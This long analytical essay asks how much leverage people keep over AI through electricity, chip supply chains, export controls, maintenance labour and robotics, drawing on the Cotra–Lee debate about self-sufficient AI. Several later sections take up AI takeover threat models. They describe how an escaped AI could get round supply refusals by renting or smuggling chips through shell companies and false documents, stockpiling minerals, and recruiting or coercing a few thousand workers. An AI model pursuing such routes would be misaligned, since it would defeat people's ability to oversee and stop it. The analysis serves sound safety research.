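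Thomas (2026), in *Data Center Developers Have Announced More Than 100 GW*, reports that the plants' operating capacity nearly doubled between June and October, while capacity under construction roughly quadrupled. Based on his June figures, that would be almost 4 gigawatts operating and a little over 4 under construction by October. Developers must have started most of these plants before the Texas pause, so the growth isn't evidence for or against the pause having worked.

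Many of the planned plants will probably never run. Axios' *A stunning U.S. gas build-out is coming — maybe* (2026) reports that Global Energy Monitor, a nonprofit, counted 189 gigawatts of gas power planned at American data centres, about twice Thomas's total. Historically, about 30 per cent of proposed American gas plants have reached operation, and Thomas expects 20 to 25 per cent of the current proposals to do so. At 25 per cent, 47 of the 189 gigawatts would reach operation, still more than ten times what was running in October.

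On-site gas plants still depend on people for several things:

- Fuel: a gas plant usually burns its fuel as the pipeline delivers it, so it has almost no stock. New Mexico blocked a pipeline that was to supply a 2.45-gigawatt plant for OpenAI and Oracle, and Thomas expects the project to miss its 2027 opening.
- Permits: in New Jersey, Microsoft's partner Nebius has struggled to get an air permit for a 400-megawatt gas plant. Seven of the nine batches of computing power that it owes Microsoft depend on that plant.
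- Equipment and parts: the most efficient gas turbines are largely sold out, so developers have bought engines meant for ships and aircraft. One placed a $1.25 billion order with Boom Supersonic, an aircraft company that had never sold a power plant.
- Crews: AB Energy, which supplies gas engines, says in BIC Magazine's *AB Energy secures 2 GW of onsite power* that its 2 gigawatts of data centre projects will support 100 to 150 service and maintenance jobs.

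Leaving the grid can make a company more dependent on a single permit. Anthropic has leased a site south of Dallas whose power plant will have no physical connection to any utility. Cleanview reports that the developer has a permit for about 490 megawatts, less than a third of the 1.6 gigawatts planned, and sees no way for a second permit to arrive before Abbott leaves office. If Hinojosa keeps her promise, Anthropic could have a finished building without enough power to run most of its chips.

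Requiring permits gives a government leverage only if the government enforces them. According to Cleanview's satellite analysis, Musk's SpaceX began installing gas turbines at a site near Brownsville before it had a permit for them. AFP's *AI's hunger for power sparks US private gas plant boom* (2026) reports that the NAACP, a civil rights group, has sued xAI for allegedly running turbines unlawfully in Mississippi. Turbines like these may power AI for years before a court rules on them.

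How long an off-grid site could last without fuel deliveries depends on the kind of power plant. S&P Global reports that about 80 per cent of data centres' on-site power resources run on natural gas. That gas would run out almost at once. A nuclear reactor typically runs for 18 to 24 months before it needs refuelling, and solar panels can work for decades, although the batteries that supply power at night wear out sooner. An AI company that expected someone to cut off its fuel would therefore have good reason to pay more for nuclear or solar power.

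Companies may also end up with both a power plant and a grid connection. Whitney notes that a site running on its own turbines has no outside backup if they fail. Thomas (2026), in *Scoop*, reports that Amazon plans to run a Texas campus on a 7.65-gigawatt gas plant at first and connect it to the grid later. Shutting down the campus might then require both the gas company and the utility to refuse to supply it.

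A data centre in orbit would need no utility or pipeline, because it would run on sunlight. In November 2025, the start-up Starcloud launched a satellite carrying one Nvidia H100 chip, which it used to train a very small language model. In January 2026, SpaceX asked the US communications regulator for permission to launch up to a million satellites to serve as data centres. These satellites would still depend on people for chips, rockets and launch licences, and a failed chip would be hard to replace.

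### From lithography machines to finished chips

Electricity is much the same wherever it comes from, so a data centre can switch between sources. The chips that train and run large AI models, often called accelerators, are much harder to replace. Making one involves the following steps:

1. ASML, a Dutch company, builds the machines that print the finest circuit patterns, using extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. No other company sells them. ASML depends in turn on the German firm Zeiss for the mirrors.
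2. Nvidia, AMD, Google and a few other companies design the chips, mostly with software from Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens.
3. TSMC prints nearly all of the leading designs on silicon wafers, mainly in Taiwan. Samsung and Intel also own EUV machines but make few of the best AI chips.
4. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the fast memory that sits beside the processor.
5. TSMC and several other firms join the processor and memory in one package.
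6. Manufacturers such as Foxconn build the packages into servers.

ASML, Zeiss and, for now, TSMC are chokepoints. The three memory makers would also be a chokepoint if they refused together. An EUV machine has about 100,000 parts and makes its light by hitting 50,000 droplets of molten tin a second with a laser, so a new competitor would need many years to build one. Even with ASML's machines and its own expertise, TSMC took more than four years after announcing its first Arizona factory in May 2020 to produce advanced chips there.

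The strongest chokepoints are far up the supply chain from the data centre, so a refusal there takes longer to have an effect. Nvidia's customers would notice within weeks if it stopped shipping. If ASML stopped selling machines, TSMC could keep making chips with the ones it has, though it would soon need ASML's spare parts and engineers. Preventing an AI from expanding next year would require Nvidia or TSMC to refuse, while a refusal by ASML would matter more for preventing someone from building a rival chip industry.

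### How long installed chips last

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Meta, 2024) has the best public figures on chip failures. Meta trained its largest model on 16,384 H100 chips and recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours. It attributed 148 of them to faulty processors and 72 to faults in the chips' memory. If each of these 220 faults had destroyed a chip, 1.3 per cent of the chips would have failed in 54 days, or about 9 per cent a year. Counting only the faulty processors, the rate would be about 6 per cent a year.

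If a data centre received no new chips and lost 9 per cent of its remaining chips each year, it would have 62 per cent of them left after five years and half after a little more than seven. At 6 per cent, it would take 11 years to lose half. These estimates are rough, because some of the faults probably needed only a restart, which would make the true loss smaller, and old chips may fail faster than new ones, which would make it larger.

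*GPU Lifetimes on Titan Supercomputer* (Ostrouchov et al., 2020) studied a machine with 18,688 graphics chips over six years and found that their reliability depended strongly on how well the cooling system removed heat. The operators also had to rework the chips' circuit boards or mountings three times. Without people to do such repairs, an AI's stock of chips might run down much sooner than Meta's figures suggest.

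Meanwhile, AI companies that could still buy chips would pull ahead. Epoch AI estimates that the total computing power of Nvidia's installed chips grew about 2.3 times a year from 2019. If that pace continued, a company that kept up with it would have 5.3 times its original computing power after two years. A company that was cut off from new chips and lost 9 per cent of its computing power a year would have 83 per cent of its original amount, or about a sixth as much as the first company if both had started with the same amount.

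A refusal to supply new chips probably wouldn't stop the company from improving its models. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the computing needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months. At that rate, each chip would do the work of eight after two years, which would far outweigh the chips lost to breakdowns. Progress would probably be slower than that, because researchers found many of these improvements by running experiments on ever more chips.

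### What the United States refused to sell China

The longest real test of refusing to supply computing power began in October 2022, when the US government banned the sale to China of Nvidia's best AI chips and of American equipment for making advanced chips. The Dutch government had kept ASML from selling EUV chipmaking machines to China since 2019, and later restricted sales of some of ASML's older machines. In December 2024, the US extended its ban to the fast memory that AI chips need.

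Nvidia wanted to keep selling to China, so it designed the H800, which calculated about as fast as the banned H100 at AI work but stayed within the limits by exchanging data with other chips more slowly. DeepSeek, the Chinese AI company, said it trained its V3 model on 2,048 of them. The US government banned the H800 in October 2023, and Nvidia replaced it with a weaker chip, the H20. The government was refusing on behalf of a supplier that wanted to sell, and each time it wrote a rule, Nvidia looked for the most powerful chip the rule allowed.

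Chinese buyers also got banned chips. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025) estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because nobody can count successful smuggling directly. Chinese companies could also rent banned chips in data centres abroad, which was generally legal.

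The largest known leak was at TSMC, which the US had barred from making advanced chips for the Chinese technology company Huawei. Allen (2025) reports in *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* that Huawei used shell companies to order more than two million processor dies for its Ascend AI chips. TSMC controlled a chokepoint and was legally required to refuse the orders, but it didn't know they came from Huawei.

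The US also relaxed its refusal to sell chips before China had replaced the ones it was missing. It stopped sales of Nvidia's H20 in April 2025 and allowed them again in July. That spring, China had restricted exports of rare-earth magnets, which American carmakers and weapons makers need. The US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, linked the return of the H20 to a trade deal over those magnets. In December, President Trump said Nvidia could sell China the much more powerful H200 if the US government received 25 per cent of the revenue. The US had a strong position in chips, but it needed China's magnets and its own companies wanted the sales.

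### China's own chips and models

The Chinese manufacturer SMIC has no EUV machines, so it makes advanced chips by printing each layer several times with older equipment, which is slower and spoils more chips. A US official told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. Huawei's published plans included two new Ascend chips for 2026, with memory of its own design. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, McGuire (2025) used those plans to estimate that Huawei would produce about 5 per cent as much total computing power as Nvidia in 2025, 4 per cent in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027. McGuire favours export controls, and his estimate depends on guesses about how many chips SMIC can make. But a falling share is plausible, since Huawei can improve every year and still fall further behind if Nvidia and TSMC improve faster.

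Reuters reported in December 2025 that a Chinese team including former ASML engineers had built a prototype EUV machine in Shenzhen. It produced EUV light but hadn't yet made a working chip. The government was aiming for chips by 2028, while people close to the project thought 2030 more realistic. If they are right, China will have replaced ASML's machines about 11 years after the Dutch refusal, with state funding and thousands of engineers.

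China trails the United States by much less in AI models than in chips. In January 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the best Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. Chinese developers had chips they bought legally before each new rule, along with smuggled and rented ones, and they had very good engineers. They could also learn from published research, and American companies accuse some of them of training on the answers of American models.

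It isn't clear how large the gap would have been without the controls. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips rather than money, so the refusal did hurt. A chip shortage may limit how many customers a company can serve more than it limits the quality of its best model. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, argues that the controls failed because they gave Huawei a protected market. But he has an obvious interest in selling to China, and China had been trying to build its own chip industry since well before 2022. Still, in 2025 Chinese officials discouraged companies from buying some of Nvidia's chips, presumably because they preferred weaker domestic chips to depending on a supplier that might refuse again.

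### What an AI could copy from China

An AI system acting for its own ends would have no state to fund an 11-year project, no factories and no engineers, so it would find it much harder than China did to build a chip industry, at least until robots could do the physical work. It might design chips or solve engineering problems faster than people can, but it would still have to get people to make the mirrors, install the machines and run the tests. It also couldn't respond to a refusal by withholding magnets, although it might be able to withhold services that people had come to rely on.

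China's ways of getting around the controls would be easier for an AI to copy. Renting chips abroad or ordering them through a shell company takes money, false documents and a few willing or deceived people. An AI trying only to keep running would also need far fewer chips than a country does, so smuggling that leaves a country short of computing power could still be enough for the AI. A model the size of DeepSeek-V3 fits on one server with eight of Nvidia's H200 chips. If 140,000 smuggled chips were H200s, they could run 17,500 copies.

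Export controls therefore suggest that a refusal can keep a rival from building large numbers of chips for years, but is unlikely to stop a determined buyer from getting some. Refusing to supply chips looks much more useful against a company that wants to fill a new gigawatt data centre, which suppliers would almost certainly notice, than against an escaped AI that rents a few servers under a false name.

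### Electricity and chips compared

The figures below assume that a refusal begins without warning and that nobody uses force to prevent it.

| | Grid electricity | Gas for an on-site plant | New AI chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Endurance | Minutes on batteries; a day or two on stored diesel | Almost none without a second fuel | Roughly 7 to 11 years until half the chips have failed, if people keep the site in repair |
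| Replacement time | Months for a small site with mobile turbines; about two years for 1.5 gigawatts, judging by Colossus | Months or years for a new pipeline or grid connection | Weeks or months for a few smuggled or rented chips; more than a decade for a new supply chain |
| Suppliers | Usually one utility at each site, but many ways to generate power | Often one pipeline at each site | One maker of EUV machines, one dominant chip manufacturer and three memory makers |

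If a utility cut off a 1.5-gigawatt data centre that had no power plant of its own, the site might be offline for nearly two years. A company that lost access to new chips might be able to keep everything running for most of a decade, but it would have no good way to replace the supply. Advance warning would help the data centre much more than the chip buyer, because a power plant can be built within two years, while building another ASML would take longer.

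## Maintenance and other physical work

AI chips can stay in use for years only if people maintain the data centre around them, because a working chip is useless once its network cable or cooling pump fails.

Data centre technicians replace failed servers and cables, restart frozen machines, and look after the pumps and pipes that carry heat away. Electricians maintain the transformers, batteries and switches. Some of this work can wait. The owner of 10,000 servers can leave a few dead ones in place for months, but a serious leak in the cooling system can shut down a whole hall.

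In 2018 Microsoft sealed 864 servers in a steel tube full of nitrogen and left it on the seabed off Orkney for two years to test how long servers last if nobody touches them. The servers failed about an eighth as often as a comparable group on land. They gave off far less heat than modern AI chips, though, and people on shore still supplied their electricity.

### How many people the work takes

Data centres employ few people for their cost. An analysis by Data Centre Geeks, cited in Information Age's *Meta's robots threaten data centre jobs*, found that an AI data centre typically employs 15 to 300 workers. Meta's $50 billion Hyperion site in Louisiana should create 7,500 jobs during construction but only 1,000 permanent ones. By Data Centre Geeks' ratio of jobs to investment, a planned data centre in Queensland would need about 700 people, but its backers promise 1,400. Developers who want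 local support have an incentive to forecast more jobs.

Most of the people AI depends on work elsewhere. A large gas power plant can run with a few dozen staff, while an American nuclear plant usually employs 500 to 800. The chip manufacturer TSMC employs more than 80,000 people, and ASML, which supplies the machines TSMC uses to print chips, employs more than 40,000. Miners, truck drivers and chemical workers supply these companies, but they also supply many other industries, so it is hard to say how many of their jobs support AI.

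A small workforce can matter a great deal. The mines around Spruce Pine, a small town in North Carolina, produce most of the very pure quartz used in the crucibles where wafer makers melt silicon. Hurricane Helene closed the mines for a few weeks in 2024. Chip production continued because manufacturers had stockpiles, but they would have struggled much more if the miners had stayed away for years.

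The United States is short of skilled tradespeople to build data centres and the power plants that supply them. *GenAI’s Human Infrastructure Challenge*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, estimates that AI will require 63,000 to 140,000 additional skilled tradespeople by 2030. Its model assumes about five person-years of skilled work for each megawatt of new data centre and six for each megawatt of new generation. At that rate, a one-gigawatt data centre with its own power plant takes about 11,000 person-years. The data centre alone takes 1.8 million hours of electricians' work, equivalent to 900 electricians working for a year.

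CSIS describes its scenarios as sensitivity tests rather than predictions. The lowest scenario assumed investment would peak in 2025, but it didn't. The shortage should last for some time in any case, because an apprenticeship takes four to five years and experienced electricians often earn more on building sites than they would teaching.

Electricians as a group therefore have considerable leverage over AI companies that want to expand, because they can easily find other work and nobody can train replacements quickly. But most of the work CSIS counts is construction. If the electricians on building sites stopped work, new data centres would open late, but existing ones would keep running as long as their own maintenance crews kept working.

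### Self-sufficient AI

In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, proposed a test for when AI would no longer need any of these people. She calls a population of AI systems self-sufficient if it could go on making more copies of itself indefinitely after every human dropped dead. The population includes the chips, power plants, factories and robots the systems rely on. An AI that only kept running until its chips failed wouldn't qualify.

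To keep running, such a population would have to use robots to repair its buildings and power supply. To multiply, it might first shrink its models to fit more copies on the same chips. Eventually it would need more chips, so it would have to mine quartz, make silicon wafers, print circuits on them, put up new buildings and find new sources of power. Over a longer period, it would have to replace materials that ran out and protect itself from dangers such as geomagnetic storms.

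Cotra's test depends on what AI systems control as well as what they could do. If AI could run power plants but people still ran them all, and those people died, the AI might not be able to build enough robots in time to save the grid. So people could keep an AI dependent by declining to hand over work it could do. Cotra doubts they would do so for long. She expects AI companies to automate their supply chain within a couple of years of when it becomes possible, and to buy up suppliers who are slow to change.

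In a later post in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, Cotra asks how much an industry's output would fall if all the people in it left. In farming it would fall by 100 per cent, because tractors and combine harvesters would stand idle. She then describes three stages through which an industry might pass:

- Adequacy: machines can just barely produce something without people. Output would still collapse if people left, but not to zero.
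- Parity: removing the machines would slow progress more than removing the people would.
- Supremacy: output would rise if people left, because they only slow the machines down. Chess has reached this stage, since a human partner can't improve on a computer's moves.

Mohseni's θ, the AI's independence from people, rises above 0 at adequacy and reaches 1 by supremacy. An AI that had only just reached adequacy in making chips, power and everything else it runs on would lose nearly all its output if people refused to work. People would still have a lot of leverage if the AI wanted to grow quickly, but they could no longer count on outlasting it, because it could rebuild slowly on its own and might be willing to wait.

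Cotra thinks it will be hard to recognise adequacy, the point at which machines can barely run an industry on their own, since no company would hand one over to machines that limited. She also expects a period in which robots do most of the work, people do odd jobs, and nobody knows how much the robots depend on them.

### Ten years or fifty

Cotra and Timothy B. Lee disagree about when AI will become self-sufficient in *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a 2026 debate in the magazine Asterisk. Cotra thinks it is more likely than not within ten years, and she wrote in her January post that it could happen within five. Lee, a journalist who has long covered self-driving cars and delivery robots, puts the chance at less than 10 per cent within 20 years. His median estimate is 50 years, and he thinks there is a 10 to 20 per cent chance that it will never happen.

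They disagree less about software. Lee wouldn't be surprised if AI were clever enough within ten years, but he expects it to lack the bodies for physical work. About six years before the debate, he visited a university where small wheeled robots made by Starship were delivering lunches. The robots worked well, and he wrote that they seemed about to spread everywhere. Starship has grown since then, but its robots are still uncommon. Lee suspects that repairs and human help cost too much for a low-margin business. He adds that Waymo now has working driverless taxis but will need years to build enough of them.

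Lunch delivery is a fairly weak guide to what would happen if robots could do almost any manual job, because far more money would be at stake. Waymo is a better guide, because its parent company, Alphabet, could afford to expand quickly, but Waymo still needed many years to make its cars reliable.

### Hands and brains

Robots can dance, which many people find hard, but they struggle to pick up a fragile object without crushing it. Lee attributes this to the human hand, which has many touch sensors and can apply exactly the right force. Clara Collier, who moderated the debate, summarised an argument by the roboticist Rodney Brooks that robots lack the sensors even to record the data they would need to learn human dexterity. She also gave the usual reply that self-driving cars make up for poor vision with lidar and radar, so robots might similarly make up for a poor sense of touch.

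Cotra suspects that today's robots need better AI more than better hardware. If so, a new model could make thousands of existing robots useful soon after its release. Some evidence supports Cotra's view. The company Physical Intelligence has performed high-precision tasks with simple grippers, as Denain and Rivière (2026) point out in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a report for Epoch AI.

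Lee also concedes that cheap, reliable robots with clumsy hands could do most jobs if someone redesigned the world's machines to have bigger knobs. People would have to do much of that redesigning, but it would be easier than building a robot hand as good as a human's.

Robot hands are improving too. AgiLink, a Chinese manufacturer, has made more than 15,000 of them and sells one with touch sensors over its whole surface, according to City News Service's *Shanghai's AgiBot Claims Over 43 Percent Global Market Share*. These are the company's own claims, and they don't show that the hand can replace a valve in a cramped pump room. The limits of robot hands seem likely to delay self-sufficient AI, but there is no good reason to think the delay will last 50 years.

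### How many robots there are

Denain and Rivière estimate that manufacturers produced about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025, with output doubling every six months. The research firm Counterpoint counted more than 38,000 shipments in the first nine months of 2026, including over 16,000 in the third quarter, as reported in IT之家's *Counterpoint：今年 Q3 全球人形机器人出货突破 1.6 万台，服务场景成核心增长驱动力* (2026). If the fourth quarter only matches the third, the 2026 total will be about 54,000, which is more than three times the output of 2025 but somewhat less than doubling every six months would produce.

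Other counts differ widely. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) gives figures for the first half of the year ranging from 19,100 worldwide to more than 30,000 from Chinese firms alone. *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push* (廖, 2026) reports that the head of a Chinese industry body claimed over 40,000 for China. The counts may differ because their compilers define "humanoid" differently. Whichever count is used, growth has surprised forecasters. *China humanoid robot commercialization accelerates, shipments to reach 50,000 in 2026* (Liao, 2026) reports that Morgan Stanley raised its forecast for China's shipments that year from 28,000 to 50,000.

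Few of these robots do work that an AI would need. Counterpoint found that most of the growth in the third quarter came from robots that serve or guide customers in places like theme parks and shops. Manufacturers and warehouses were still running trials. AgiBot, the largest supplier, expected to have about 1,000 robots in one company's theme parks by the end of the year. These robots are evidence that their makers can build in quantity, which supports Cotra, but not that anyone can build a robot to repair a power line.

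Lee expects most automation to come from specialised machines instead, such as robot arms fixed to a factory floor, with a person nearby to bring them parts, and so far he has been right. *Robotics Advances, Leaders Take Center Stage* (2026) cites the International Federation of Robotics, which counted a record 5 million industrial robots in use in 2025. Factories installed more than 600,000 that year, about 38 times the number of humanoids produced. Those machines made workers more productive but seldom let a factory run without them. Lee would therefore take a rapid rise in the number of humanoids as a sign that he was wrong, even if the humanoids weren't very good.

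He thinks it would take 10 to 20 years to get from a good prototype to between 100 million and a billion affordable robots. Denain and Rivière's figures suggest this could happen faster. They ask what would happen if robots became able to do most manual work and demand surged at the end of 2027. They think manufacturers could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and that 5 to 10 million is plausible. If output then doubled every year, which they don't assume, the total number built would pass 100 million between about 2033 and 2036, six to nine years after the surge.

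That calculation depends heavily on when robots become capable enough to cause the surge, which Denain and Rivière don't try to predict. The surge would also need many more reducers, the precision gears that turn a motor's fast spin into force at a joint. The world makes enough for about 500,000 humanoids a year, and hands as complex as those on Tesla's Optimus robot could triple the number each robot needs.

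Denain and Rivière estimate that factories making 10 million humanoid robots a year would also employ between 40,000 and 120,000 people. Those workers could stop the supply of robots by refusing to work, but most of their jobs would require little advanced skill, and companies could train replacements while building a factory. China may have more leverage, because its firms made about 97 per cent of the humanoids shipped in the first half of 2026. It could refuse to export robots, as it has restricted exports of rare-earth magnets.

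### What happens when robots break

Robots that need constant repairs can leave an AI as dependent on people as before. Lee compares a prototype that runs for an hour or two on a battery and breaks within days with a human body, which can work for decades and heal its own cuts. If an AI had a million robots, each broke down once a week, and each repair took a person four hours, the AI would need 100,000 full-time repairers. If each robot broke down once a year, it would need fewer than 2,000. Robots that could repair one another might need no people, but repair work takes dexterity and good judgement, so it is unlikely to be among the first jobs that robots master.

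Robots are already cheap. PrimeBOT's personal robots start at 19,999 yuan, or about $3,000, according to Global Times' *PrimeBOT’s 10,000th personal robot rolls off production line*. Business robots cost more. Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026) says AgiBot earned nearly 2 billion yuan in the first half of 2026 and shipped 9,700 humanoids, which comes to roughly $30,000 per robot if the company earned little from anything else.

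The cost of a robot's work depends heavily on how long the robot lasts. A $30,000 robot that lasts 20,000 hours costs $1.50 per hour of use, before electricity and repairs. If it lasts only 1,000 hours, it costs $30 per hour, which is more than many workers earn. Shipment counts don't measure how long robots last. Robots in shops have to work around the clock, and IT之家 reports that this exposes reliability problems that laboratory tests miss.

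### Robots in Meta's data centres

Meta has been testing robots on technicians' work in its data centres. *Meta prova i robot nei data center* (Bai, 2026) summarises a WIRED investigation based on interviews with current and former employees. One trial uses a robot arm to turn servers off and on, and another uses a robot to swap network cables. Some sites already have a much simpler device, like a mechanical finger, that presses a computer's power button on a remote command.

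One anonymous employee, a technician, estimated that robots could take over as much as 80 per cent of some people's work if the trials succeeded. TechRadar's *Meta is testing robot arms inside data centers* turns this into a warning that robots could replace 80 per cent of human roles, which is a stronger claim because the original estimate concerned only some jobs.

The robots still need a lot of help. TechRadar reports that two-armed robots at Meta's Iowa site have handled cables under human supervision for about a year, and that workers complain about how long autonomous robots spend charging. Another robot inspects equipment with a greyscale camera that can't tell a green light from a red one, so people have to check some of the faults, according to Assodigitale's *Meta testa robot per automatizzare le attività nei suoi data center* (2026). A colour camera would solve that problem cheaply.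 It will be harder to make a robot that can work on expensive, tightly packed AI servers without damaging them, though Bai reports that robots have improved since earlier trials, in which some crushed the servers.

Meta says it needs more skilled workers. That could be true even if the robots work, because the company is building so many data centres. If robots did 80 per cent of the work at each data centre and Meta had five times as many, it would employ as many technicians as before. Each technician would then be responsible for five times as much computing, so a walkout by the same number of people would do more damage.

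### Knowledge that nobody has written down

Lee thinks that if everyone in the chip industry disappeared but left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories. Thousands of people in Taiwan have what economists and engineers call tacit knowledge, which no manual contains. For example, they know which setting stops a particular machine from causing a particular defect.

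TSMC's experience in Arizona partly supports him. The company already knew how to make the chips, yet in 2023 it postponed production at its first factory there by about a year because it couldn't find enough people experienced in installing the equipment. The delay shows that such knowledge moves slowly, but it lasted about a year rather than decades because TSMC could send technicians from Taiwan to help and to teach others.

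Cotra replies that companies will train AI on this knowledge because it is profitable. She also expects AI to become much better at learning an unfamiliar job by reading, experimenting and making mistakes. Lee doubted that chip makers would gain much. Modern chip factories already use automatic vehicles to carry wafers between machines, so he thought the remaining people mostly deal with problems, and replacing them would save only their wages. Cotra and Collier answered that TSMC can't build factories fast enough to meet demand, partly because it lacks trained people. Cotra's argument is stronger, because a factory that opens a year earlier by needing fewer specialists could be worth far more than their salaries.

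Chip workers might be able to slow the automation of maintenance. Robots often learn manual work by imitating people, so a technician who wears a camera while she repairs a machine may be helping to train her replacement. If technicians refused to be recorded, they would keep their leverage for longer. But the company might need only a few technicians to agree, and each technician could expect a colleague to accept a bonus for being recorded if she turned it down.

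AI Impacts, a research organisation, adds that an AI can't be sure it has such skills until it has tried them. If it killed or abandoned the people who maintain its supply chain before running the whole chain itself, it would be risking its survival on untested skills. Practising first would be hard to hide, because people can see who is running a chip factory much more easily than what an AI intends. A commenter objected that the post underestimates how an AI might get around such obstacles if it really tried. Companies may also ask AI to run the factories, which would let it practise openly.

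### The last 1 per cent

Lee thinks robots may soon do 95 to 99 per cent of many jobs while people continue to do the rest. He recalls that Waymo's software handled about 99 per cent of situations correctly ten years ago, and that it proved very hard to predict when it would reach 99.99 per cent. The remaining situations were rare and unlike one another, so solving one did little to help solve the others.

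The last 1 per cent of maintenance work can require much more than 1 per cent of the original workforce. Suppose 2,000 data centres each employed 100 technicians, and robots now do 99 per cent of their work. The remaining work would fill only 2,000 jobs. But if every site needs a person within reach day and night, each needs about five people to cover the shifts, or 10,000 in all. The same is true of mines, substations and chemical plants.

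Cotra expects general-purpose robots to solve most of this problem. Programmers used to automate mental tasks one at a time, starting with arithmetic and chess. Then language models learned to write essays, answer questions and program computers at around the same time, because companies trained them on a broad range of text. She thinks robots trained on a broad range of physical work will make similar progress and handle tasks they have never seen.

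The comparison lends some support to her forecast, but robots have no equivalent of the enormous record of writing that people had already left on the web. Mistakes are also more serious. A language model can write a faulty program and try again in seconds, whereas a robot that opens the wrong valve may shut down a plant for a month.

An AI could also do without some of the last 1 per cent. It could leave broken servers in place, as Microsoft did in its seabed data centre, or stop using a mine that needed too much human help. An AI trying only to survive could give up far more of the economy than one trying to keep growing.

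### Routes without robots

Cotra thinks AI might become self-sufficient without building millions of humanoids. A very intelligent AI could direct people and robots in biology laboratories to develop tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves. In her January post, she imagines that AI systems might eventually run inside something like bacteria, which can multiply within hours using common elements such as carbon and oxygen.

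Lee doesn't rule this out, but he thinks it might take decades. He observes that people have built aeroplanes that outperform birds in some ways, but are nowhere near building a machine that can land on a branch and use as little energy as a bird. Living tissue that repairs itself may be similarly far beyond current engineering.

This disagreement is hard to settle because it depends on how quickly an AI much cleverer than any person could invent things, and no such AI exists. Nobody could anticipate this kind of progress by counting robots. However, the AI would at first need people to run experiments and supply equipment and chemicals, so laboratories and their suppliers could refuse to help if they understood what the work was for.

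### An AI that needs only a few people

People could lose most of their leverage long before AI became self-sufficient. Cotra guesses that it now takes tens of millions of people to sustain the world's AI systems, but she would like someone to map the whole supply chain and track the number as it falls. She worries most about it reaching thousands or hundreds, because an AI might then manage with a small group of people who had changed sides or been coerced by it.

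The table below assumes that an AI, or a ruler who controlled it, paid $200,000 a year to each person it needed, and that the world has about 6 billion adults.

| People needed | Yearly cost | Share of the world's adults |
|---|---|---|
| 30 million | $6 trillion | 1 in 200 |
| 1 million | $200 billion | 1 in 6,000 |
| 10,000 | $2 billion | 1 in 600,000 |

Nobody could easily pay 30 million people that much, but OpenAI's annualised revenue in August 2026 was about 20 times the cost of paying 10,000. An AI that needed so few might not have to pay them all. Some people would help because they admired it or believed it would treat them well after it won. It could also threaten people, and 10,000 would be much easier to watch closely than 30 million.

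AI could make these workers easier to replace as well. Cotra describes unskilled people who wear cameras and earpieces and do what an AI tells them. If a technician with ten years' experience refuses to repair a transformer, her employer may have nobody else to send. But an AI that can talk any reasonably fit adult through the repair can hire someone else that afternoon. The AI would need human labour as much as before, but no individual worker could gain much by refusing to work, just as identical power plants gain little from a data centre's need for electricity.

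Lee agrees that an AI could run a society this way in theory, at least a decade before robots could replace people completely. But he thinks it would take tens of millions of people rather than a thousand, and he hopes they wouldn't put up with it. Someone has to climb telephone poles, crawl under buildings to connect cables, cut timber and deal with whatever the robots can't do at each mine. These jobs are in different places, so the AI couldn't gather its workers in one guarded town. To get a mineral from a mine in Chile, for example, it would need somebody at that mine.

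Lee's argument is strong for today's economy, which makes an enormous variety of goods for people, but weaker for an AI that has no use for most of those goods. Such an AI would still need food for its workers, but not fashion, tourism or new kitchens. It could also stockpile minerals before breaking with the people who mined them. The number of people it needed would therefore depend on how long it had to last and how fast it wanted to grow. A few thousand people might keep some data centres running for several years, while building new chips could still take millions.

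Scattered workers are harder to control but also harder to organise. Miners in Chile and cable layers in Ohio may never hear about each other's refusals, and most of them don't think of themselves as working for AI. Rare skills may protect workers' leverage better than large numbers do. AI Impacts argues that an AI would find it much harder to win over everyone with the skills it needed than to recruit a small group of its own choosing. If only a few thousand engineers can keep ASML's machines working, the AI can't replace them with whoever is most willing, though it might still win their cooperation by paying them very well.
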